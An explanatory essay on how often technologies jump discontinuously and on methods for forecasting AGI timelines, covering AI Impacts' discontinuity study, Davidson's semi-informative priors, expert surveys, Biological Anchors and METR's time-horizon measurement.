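Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. These twelve are not independent, because the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three. The researchers measured the height of structures in several ways that gave the same record at that time.

Large, robust discontinuities, each worth at least a century of progress, occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or one per trend every thousand years. They still accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress because each one was so big. Similarly, if someone saves a dollar a day for 1,000 days and receives a single gift of $163 during that time, the gift makes up 14 percent of her total.

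The 14 percent is also an average across all the trends, most of which had no such jump. In those that did, the jump supplied 38 percent of the progress. A large jump is therefore unlikely in any given year, but a forecaster who extends a curve far enough to include one may miss more than a third of the total progress.

The result was higher than the group had expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the survey was complete, described jumps of even ten years as rare and counted about five that the group had verified. By 2020 Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had earlier thought few existed because good cases were hard to find. Later the researchers received better suggestions and came across jumps where they had not been looking for them.

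### A threshold, a rival and a false ceiling

John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919, in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest passenger liners. A chart of crossing speeds up to that year would have included only ships, which had been getting faster gradually for about eighty years.

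Aircraft had been improving gradually too. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record liner averaged in 1909. AI Impacts calculates that if it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed for sixteen years before they could fly that far, so all of that gain appeared at once on the chart of crossing speeds. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 show only one discontinuity of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956.

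The discovery therefore came before the jump. A forecaster in 1910 already knew that powered flight was possible and could have estimated when aircraft would cross the Atlantic by plotting their range over time, though not by plotting the speeds of past crossings.

Early progress on intercontinental missiles also didn't show up in the record for the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic, which piloted aircraft held until 1957. That August the Soviet Union tested the R-7, which probably travelled at about 10,000 knots. By AI Impacts' rough calculation, early missiles of this kind cut the time from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

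A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. A missile too slow to break the speed record by a wide margin would simply have fallen into the sea. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a projectile goes furthest when launched at 45 degrees, and its range is then its launch speed squared divided by the acceleration of gravity. For the shortest crossing:

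- Range needed: about 1,600 miles, or 2,600 kilometres
- Launch speed: √(9.8 × 2,600,000) ≈ 5,050 metres per second
- Horizontal part of that speed: 5,050 ÷ √2 ≈ 3,570 metres per second, or about 6,900 knots

The Lockheed Constellation, which set the crossing record in 1945, flew at 288 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that the first missile would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots to avoid being a discontinuity of a century or more. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

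Grace argues that someone could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and anyone who plotted both could have seen that rockets would take the record by a huge margin as soon as they were fast enough to make the crossing. This was visible at the time, because the German V-2 rocket had already set altitude records in 1942 and 1944. But the forecaster would have needed to know to include rockets. Nobody could have predicted the atom bomb this way in the 1930s, because there were no weaker fission weapons to plot.

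The superconductor of 1987 did depend on a discovery. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. The first one physicists found, mercury in 1911, worked only within about 4 kelvin of absolute zero. Over the next 75 years they found materials that worked at slightly higher temperatures, but none reached 30 kelvin. Physicists thought the accepted theory, which won its creators a Nobel Prize in 1972, ruled out superconductors much above that temperature.

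In 1986 researchers testing ceramics instead of metal alloys found one that superconducted at 35 kelvin, barely above the supposed ceiling and only 26 years ahead of the trend. The following year another ceramic in the same family reached 93 kelvin. At the record's previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, that 58-kelvin increase would have taken about 140 years. Chu (2026), in *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS*, recalls that the result went "against all theoretical predictions and prevailing beliefs of the time".

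A forecaster in 1985 who relied on the trend would have expected superconductivity at 93 kelvin in the twenty-second century, and one who relied on the theory would have expected it never to happen. The theory described the known superconductors well, but it made the forecast worse because physicists extended its limit to materials that nobody had tried.

The trend was also a poor guide after the jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the average rise from 1986 onwards at 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate, and the record passed 130 kelvin by 1993. Extending that rate from 1993 would have predicted room-temperature superconductors by about 2021. But the record at ordinary pressure stayed at about 133 kelvin (minus 220 degrees Fahrenheit) for more than thirty years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature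 record set at ordinary pressures*.

Jumps often come with a change in the pace of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concludes that someone who has just seen a jump should expect further rapid progress, though she presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. Judging by the superconductors, the fast period may be short, and no one can tell from the jump alone how long it will last.

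### Important advances without a jump

Researchers at AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a discontinuity somewhere because it is one of the best-known discoveries in medicine. They looked at syphilis, a major use of the drug, and found no jump of more than ten years' progress in American deaths or cases. The steepest fall in deaths, in about 1940, equaled five years of earlier progress. In June 1942 there was still only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients.

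This is partly because doctors already had an effective treatment. A course of arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin worked in about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course. If the older treatment cured about 90 percent of that quarter, and penicillin cured 85 percent of nearly everyone, the share of all patients cured rose from around 23 percent to around 80 percent. A chart of each drug's cure rate among patients who complete treatment would not show this improvement.

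Even the overall burden of treatment may not have jumped, because the arsenic drug was already a great advance in 1910, when the usual remedy was mercury. But the evidence is thin. The researchers found no figures for cases before 1941, and they did not check whether the old and new cure rates were based on the same definition of a cure. They also considered penicillin's effect on only one disease, so it may have caused a jump in treating another.

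AlexNet, a neural network that labelled photographs, is a similar case in AI. In 2012 it mislabelled 16.4 percent of the images in the annual ImageNet competition. Every other team that year, and every team in the competition's first two years, mislabelled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was only two years old, so the finding is weak evidence for or against a jump.

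Measuring jumps in years of progress also has the drawback that the faster a field improves, the more an invention has to achieve to count. In a field that improves by 1 percent a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about 10 percent. In a field that improves by 50 percent a year, it is a gain of about 58 times, and a hundred years of progress would be a gain of about 400 million billion times. A large discontinuity is therefore almost impossible in a field that is already improving very fast. The survey also would not have counted an unexpected jump of three years, which makes a big difference to someone trying to decide whether a goal is five or ten years away.

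### A count from a broader list

AI Impacts picked trends because someone suspected a jump in them, so its 32 percent can't be the rate for technology in general. In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to get closer to that rate. He started from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not.

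He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the list. For a stricter figure, he assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for "large" and "robust", which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8 percent. That assumption is roughly in line with the little evidence available. Of the eight technologies that were also in the AI Impacts survey, he had rated seven as plausibly big discontinuities, and the survey had found large, robust ones in three.

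Sempere also estimated a yearly rate for technologies that do have a big discontinuity. He counted the years from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, or a rate of about 1 percent a year. He used only eleven technologies, all of which had already jumped. Including those that will jump in the future would probably lengthen the average wait and lower the rate. The starting date matters even more. When he included printing and counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait was 1,055 years and the rate fell to 0.1 percent.

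Treating these as constant hazard rates gives the chance of at least one jump in ten years:

- At 0.1 percent a year, the AI Impacts average: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0 percent
- At 1 percent a year, for a technology that has a big jump at some point: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

The second figure applies only to technologies that will jump, and nobody knows in advance which those are. If a technology has an 8 to 24 percent chance of being one of them, its overall chance of jumping in ten years is about 0.8 to 2.3 percent. The two studies' estimates for a technology picked from a list are therefore similar, although their methods were very different.

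The AI Impacts average also includes ancient trends in which almost nothing happened for thousands of years. When the researchers pooled the years of all their trends, instead of averaging each trend's rate, they got only about 0.02 percent a year. Jumps were more common in the twentieth century, when six of the ten events produced seven of the fourteen large, robust discontinuities (the 1919 flight counts for both passengers and weapons). If all 38 trends had covered the whole century, that would be 7 jumps in 3,800 years of records, or about 0.18 percent a year. Many covered less, so the rate was somewhat higher, but that still implies only a few percent per decade.

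If each trend has a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump per year, someone who watches 38 independent trends for ten years has about a 32 percent chance of seeing at least one. Hand-picked examples of jumps or forecasting failures are therefore a poor guide to how often extrapolating any one trend fails.

### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends, because of how it chose the trends it studied. The frequencies could also be too low, since the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and had not fully investigated about fifty of the suggestions they received. Sempere's wider list avoids the selection problem but relies on his own impressions, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He counted aviation as a big discontinuity because of the Wright brothers. The AI Impacts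 airspeed records start with the Wrights in 1903, so they contain no earlier trend to compare with the first flight.

Like the atom bomb, the first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, was a huge jump on one measure and not on another. It was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner, and there was no jump for messages that long. The cable also failed after about a month.

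The researchers found far more jumps in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 single-feature trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Only three trends tried to measure the overall value of a technology after its costs, and none had a discontinuity. One likely reason is that a designer can push one feature very far by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air to hit a city 75 miles away, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. However, overall value is also hard to measure, so jumps in it would be easier to miss.

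Most of the ten jumps did not need a recent discovery. The telegraph already worked on land, and rockets and aircraft had been flying for years. The Great Eastern was built largely because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be a good idea. The George Washington Bridge is a borderline case, because its design relied on a new and unconfirmed theory of how stiff a long bridge has to be. Only the atom bomb and the superconductor came soon after a surprising discovery in basic science. Grace wondered whether such surprises make jumps more likely, but the eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps.

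A forecaster therefore can't use the frequency of jumps as the frequency of discoveries. If only two in ten jumps came from new science, the chance that a discovery will cause a large jump in a given trend is several times lower than the one percent per decade calculated above. But a major discovery can also occur without causing a large jump in any quantity being tracked, as penicillin did.

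## Estimating a date without a curve: rates of discovery and expert surveys

A forecaster can't learn how often discoveries come by counting jumps, but can learn something from how long people have already searched for one. Similarly, someone who has waited twenty minutes at a bus stop with no timetable has some reason to think that buses don't come every two minutes, even without knowing where the bus is. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such estimates.

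### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100 percent, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), or 80 percent after three sunrises. This equals the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

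If nobody has made a discovery after n years of trying, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021) applied this formula to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, so the formula gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the following year and about 20 percent by the end of 2036.

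Davidson did not believe this figure. The same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. The answer also depends on how much time counts as one attempt. Using a month instead of a year raises the chance for the first ten years to 99 percent, and using two years lowers it to 83 percent. Changing the unit changes nothing about AI, so the rule must be adding information that the forecaster does not have.

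### Choosing the first year's chance

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the 50 percent with a first-year chance, f, that the forecaster chooses from other evidence. After n years of failure, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 1/f). The chance of success within the next m years follows from multiplying the chances of failure:

- Failure next year: (n + 1/f − 1)/(n + 1/f)
- Failure the year after that: (n + 1/f)/(n + 1/f + 1)
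- Failure in all m years, after each numerator cancels the denominator before it: (n + 1/f − 1)/(m + n + 1/f − 1)
- At least one success: m/(m + n + 1/f − 1)

In 2026 researchers have gone 70 years without AGI, so for the ten years to 2036, n is 70 and m is 10:

| First-year chance f | Chance for the first ten years, from 1956 | Chance for the ten years to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 90.9% | 12.3% |
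| 1/100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The choice of f changes the answer by a factor of thirteen. The seventy years of failure matter much less, except to someone who started out very hopeful. With f at 1/300, the failures lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2 to 2.6 percent, because someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be surprised by seventy years without success. Someone who argues that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long is therefore relying mostly on an initial belief about how hard the problem was.

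A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the report, called the method useless because AGI had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The reader is right that there was no clear first trial, but f does not have to describe a real event in 1956. In the formula, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, or a 25 percent chance within a century. People can debate whether a goal like AGI should take that long without identifying the first attempt, though they still need some evidence for their answer.

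### Reference classes for an unmade discovery

Davidson looked for that evidence in four reference classes. He thought the most informative was ambitious technologies that an established field of science or engineering has explicitly tried to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list left out failures, so he lowered his estimate of f to 1/300, though he considered 1/50 a possible optimistic figure.

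He used two other classes to set ceilings on f. Technologies that transform work and society have been very rare, and assuming that there have been two, he put f below 1/130. He also supposed that scientists and engineers are now trying to build ten transformative technologies. If all ten had a high chance, we should expect several to arrive every decade. He thought that unrealistic, so he set a ceiling of 1/100. This helps guard against overestimating AGI's chances, since a method that gives AGI a good chance should not also predict that fusion and eight other transformative technologies are about to arrive.

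For mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved, he had a measured rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. AI Impacts updated the list in 2020. The researchers kept unsolved conjectures in the data, since leaving them out would make conjectures seem to be settled faster than they are. One posed in 1950 and still open in 2020, for example, shows that a conjecture can stay open for 70 years.

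The share still open fell along an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that half the conjectures remained open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. In terms of a hazard rate:

- Chance of a solution per year: ln 2 ÷ 117 ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170
- Chance of a solution within ten years: 1 − 0.5^(10/117) ≈ 5.8 percent

On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. In Davidson's formula, each year of failure lowers the chance of success in the next, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. One would expect a conjecture's chances to fall with age too, since mathematicians should solve the easy ones first. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for the greater difficulty of those that remained, or there are too few data to show the decline.

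The sample may also be biased. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the measured rate too high, or if it was hard, which would make the rate too low. The rate can also change. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that one OpenAI model recently solved three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Davidson considered this class the best measured of the four but the least relevant, because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

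He settled on an f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He called all the arguments behind it fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

### Start dates, researchers and computers

The estimate also depends on the starting year. People have tried to automate their work for thousands of years, so one could start in 5000 BC instead of 1956. That adds almost seven thousand years of failure and lowers the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 to about 0.2 percent for any reasonable value of f. But a typical year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than 1990 did. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 220 modern years. With f at 1/300, the chance was then 2.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for a 1956 start. Starting in 2000, around when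 computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raised it to 4.8 percent.

Counting research effort instead of years made more difference. Davidson treated every 1 percent increase in the total work ever done on AI as one trial, where the unit of work is one researcher working for a year. He assumed that an f of 1/300 suits a field whose total grows by 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. The field was therefore getting through trials faster than usual:

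- Trials per year at 4.3 percent growth: ln 1.043 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 4.2
- Trials per year at 11 percent growth: ln 1.11 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 10.5
- Ordinary years of research per year of AI research: 10.5 ÷ 4.2 = 2.5
- Past effort, 1956 to 2020: 64 × 2.5 = 160 ordinary years
- Future effort, 2020 to 2036: 16 × 2.5 = 40 ordinary years
- Chance of AGI by 2036: 40/(40 + 160 + 299) ≈ 8 percent

This is about twice the 4.2 percent he got from counting calendar years. He also tried treating each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system as a trial, and got a central estimate of 15 percent. On his assumptions, this computing power had grown by nearly eighteen factors of ten since 1956 and would grow by another three to six by 2036. These versions still depend on extending curves, but of spending, prices and staff rather than what AI can do. They therefore avoid having to mark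 AGI on a chart of performance, but go wrong if investment slows or speeds up unexpectedly.

AGI may also need several discoveries instead of one. Davidson modelled this by requiring two independent advances while keeping the chance of reaching AGI within a century at 25 percent. The chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, because two advances are very unlikely to both arrive in the first few years of that period, so more of the 25 percent falls later. The model also assumes that nobody knows how many of the advances researchers have already made. Someone who is sure that both are still missing should give a lower figure.

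To combine the versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight and then reduced the weight of those that had most strongly predicted AGI before 2020. If someone starts with equal weight on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, sixty-four years of failure reduce the weight on 1/10 from a third to about 7 percent and raise the weight on 1/1000 to 56 percent. Davidson also allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible. His final estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 percent, and a 20 percent chance by 2100. If researchers had not built AGI by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6 percent.

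### What the calculation leaves out

The same method would have done better than the explosives curve at forecasting the atom bomb. Suppose a forecaster in 1933 counted thirty years of failure from 1903, when Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives. With f at 1/300, the chance that someone would release atomic energy by 1945 is 12/(12 + 30 + 299), or about 3.5 percent. With f at 1/50, it is 13 percent. Both probabilities are low for something that happened, but extrapolating the explosives curve gave a date of about the year 7500.

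In January 1939, however, this forecaster would have lowered the estimate for 1945 from 3.5 to 1.8 percent, because six more years had passed without success and only six remained. Physicists had good reason to raise their estimates, because they had just learned of fission. The calculation includes only the number of failures, so its result is the same whether researchers are stuck or have just found what they needed.

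Davidson acknowledged that his framework excludes all evidence of how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, which some people consider the most important evidence available. In 2021 he thought this made his figures for the next few years too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The framework also ignores later advances in AI, which could make its figures too low. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but had not done so. We therefore don't know from past cases whether events assigned an 8 percent chance by this method happen about 8 percent of the time.

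### Two surveys of experts

Experts can consider what this calculation omits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute regularly questions the same panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events.

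The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

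The 2050 date therefore applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying by 80 percent gives approximate overall chances:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

The overall chance thus reaches 50 percent between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers. They also estimate when people will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it.

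Even so, the experts' 20 percent by 2039 is higher than any of the simple calculations above gives. For the thirteen years from 2026, an f of 1/300 gives 3.4 percent, and even Laplace's rule, which Davidson rejected as far too hopeful, gives 15.5 percent. The experts must be relying on more than the number of years that researchers have failed, presumably on what they have seen AI systems do. Whether that makes their figure more accurate depends on how well they can judge how far AI still has to go.

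AI Impacts, which runs the other survey, has asked similar questions for longer. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

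This survey asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of it by 2042, whereas the 2016 forecast had put that date at 2061. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those in earlier rounds, so changes in wording are unlikely to explain the shift. Different people answered each time, but they came from similar populations.

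### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable. The dates by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance were much later:

| Year of survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

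A machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job can do the surgeon's job, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two questions in the 2016 survey as worded to be logically equivalent. Slow adoption is not a good explanation for a later date, because the definition of high-level machine intelligence that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and the occupations question also asked what machines could do, not what employers would use them for.

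The researchers who ran the latest round do not know why the gap is so large, according to Portfolio, though differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it. People may find it easier to imagine a machine doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing every nurse, judge and plumber. In 2024, the choice of question moved the date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI moved the date for tasks by only 19 years. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved two years closer and the date for occupations moved 26 years further away, so even the direction in which opinion seems to be changing can depend on the question.

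The early dates for tasks and occupations are fewer years apart than the later ones, though the ratio is similar. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, respondents gave a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task within 9 years, and the same chance of machines doing every occupation within 20 years.

Grace has observed another such effect. When researchers estimate how fast their field is moving, their answers imply later dates for human-level AI than the dates they give directly. Suppose a researcher thinks her field has come a fifth of the way to human performance in the last twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take eighty more years, but if asked directly, she might say thirty. She may expect progress to accelerate or a discovery to cover much of the distance at once, or she may never have compared her two answers. A survey that asks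 only one of the two questions can't show which explanation is right.

Wording does not always matter this much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey asked in four different ways about the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the fourth. These answers are fairly consistent, which makes the inconsistency about dates more striking, though they could still be wrong.

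The headline date also depends on how the answers are combined. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) covers an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000. For a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. A few people raised the mean by choosing very distant years, and nobody could balance them with an equally distant year in the past. The median is usually a better guide to a typical opinion, but it would stay the same if everyone who said 2100 had said 3000.

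### What experts can know about an unmade discovery

People who answer surveys may differ from those who do not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers optimistic about what their field can achieve. According to Portfolio, the latest AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts found people to survey. These researchers may know about results that others have not seen, though they also have a financial interest in sounding confident.

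A larger sample would reduce random error but not mistakes that most respondents share. If researchers have all read the same papers and none of them knows the missing method, surveying ten times as many will not reveal it. Nuclear physicists in the summer of 1938 would probably have given late dates for atomic energy, and a poll of every physicist in the world would have given much the same answer as a poll of fifty.

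Surveys are better at showing how experts react to a discovery after it has been made. Physicists revised their views within weeks of hearing about fission. The AI Impacts date for machines doing every task moved twelve years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, after moving only two years in the previous six. A forecaster outside the field can infer from such a shift that researchers think something important has happened. But such a large shift in one year also means that many of the earlier answers missed something important, and the new ones may too. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. The institute notes that before its 2026 survey had closed, one AI model had nearly reached the level on a software benchmark that the panel expected by the end of the year.

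Surveys can also show whether people who think a discovery is missing give late dates for AGI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52 percent thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, while 19 percent thought current methods were enough and 26 percent thought they might be. Yet 66 percent said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 people, nearly a fifth of the sample, must have said both that AGI needed a discovery and that it was here or less than five years away. Some may have answered carelessly, since anyone who thinks AGI already exists can't consistently say it still needs a discovery. The others expected someone to make a fundamental discovery within five years, although nothing in the poll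 suggests they knew what it would be.

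## What extrapolation has got right and wrong about AI

People who answer a poll rarely explain how they chose their dates, but forecasters who extend a curve have to write down their inputs, so others can look for the faulty one if the forecast fails. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion calculations a second. He extended the curve of computing power to estimate that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers did reach that speed by then, but nobody knew how to make them do what a brain does.

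### From brains to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a more elaborate forecast, known as Biological Anchors. She wanted to date transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations it would take to train such a system using the methods of 2020. Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the calculations that animal brains had done in the course of evolution.
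2. Project how many calculations developers could afford, given their growing budgets and the falling price of computing.
3. Project how quickly better algorithms would reduce the number needed.
4. Find the year in which developers could afford the number needed.

The median date was in the early 2050s.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the biological figures were irrelevant to when AGI would arrive. He argued that the computation AGI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, and that a brain uses computation too differently from a computer for the brain's total to show how much a computer would need. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Forecasters can plot computing power, but they have no curve for the growth of the relevant knowledge or for how it changes the computation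 needed.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander looks back from 2026 at the forecast. He uses John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The comparison also covers Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The figures below are annual growth factors. The other two figures imply the assumed growth in computation.

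| Input | Assumed | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra thus came fairly close on computation, which meant anticipating the enormous spending on data centres. Her largest error was about algorithms. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She thought progress towards a whole mind would be slower than progress on a narrow test that researchers could aim at directly, so she assumed a factor of 1.3 a year, or a halving every 2.6 years. The measured factor was 3.0, or a halving every seven or eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

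A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Alexander says the model had about twelve factors of ten to cross. If growth is constant from 2020:

- At 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years, or about 2042
- With only the algorithms corrected, at 2.8 × 3.0 = 8.4 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 8.4 ≈ 13 years, or about 2033
- With both corrected, at 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years, or about 2032

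When Crox put the measured figures into Davidson's full model, it gave 2030. By comparison, a tenfold error in the computation needed would move the date by less than two years in any of these versions. The result depended more on a growth rate that Cotra said she had spent the least time on than on the strange biological guesses that critics had mostly attacked. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this at the time in a critique about Moore's law, but only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. Cotra had given less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

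This review can't settle Yudkowsky's objection. Alexander calls the forecast about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with current expectations, because AGI has not arrived by his definitions. Researchers have measured the growth rates, but the amount of computation needed for AGI is still a guess. Alexander counts one point against Yudkowsky, who expected a change of method too large to treat as more efficient use of computation. Alexander thinks no such change has happened. But Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, someone would probably find better ones sooner, and his expectation of an earlier date now looks sensible.

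### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra extended the inputs to AI. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI systems can do and expresses it in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

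log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human minutes)

Suppose the fit for one system gives a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. Even odds mean log-odds of zero, and an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39:

- 50 percent horizon: log₂ t = 3.6 ÷ 0.6 = 6, so t = 64 minutes
- 80 percent horizon: log₂ t = (3.6 − 1.39) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.7, so t ≈ 13 minutes

The same system therefore has a horizon of about an hour or about a quarter of an hour, depending on how reliable it has to be. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50 percent horizon does not mean that a system has an even chance on every task of that length.

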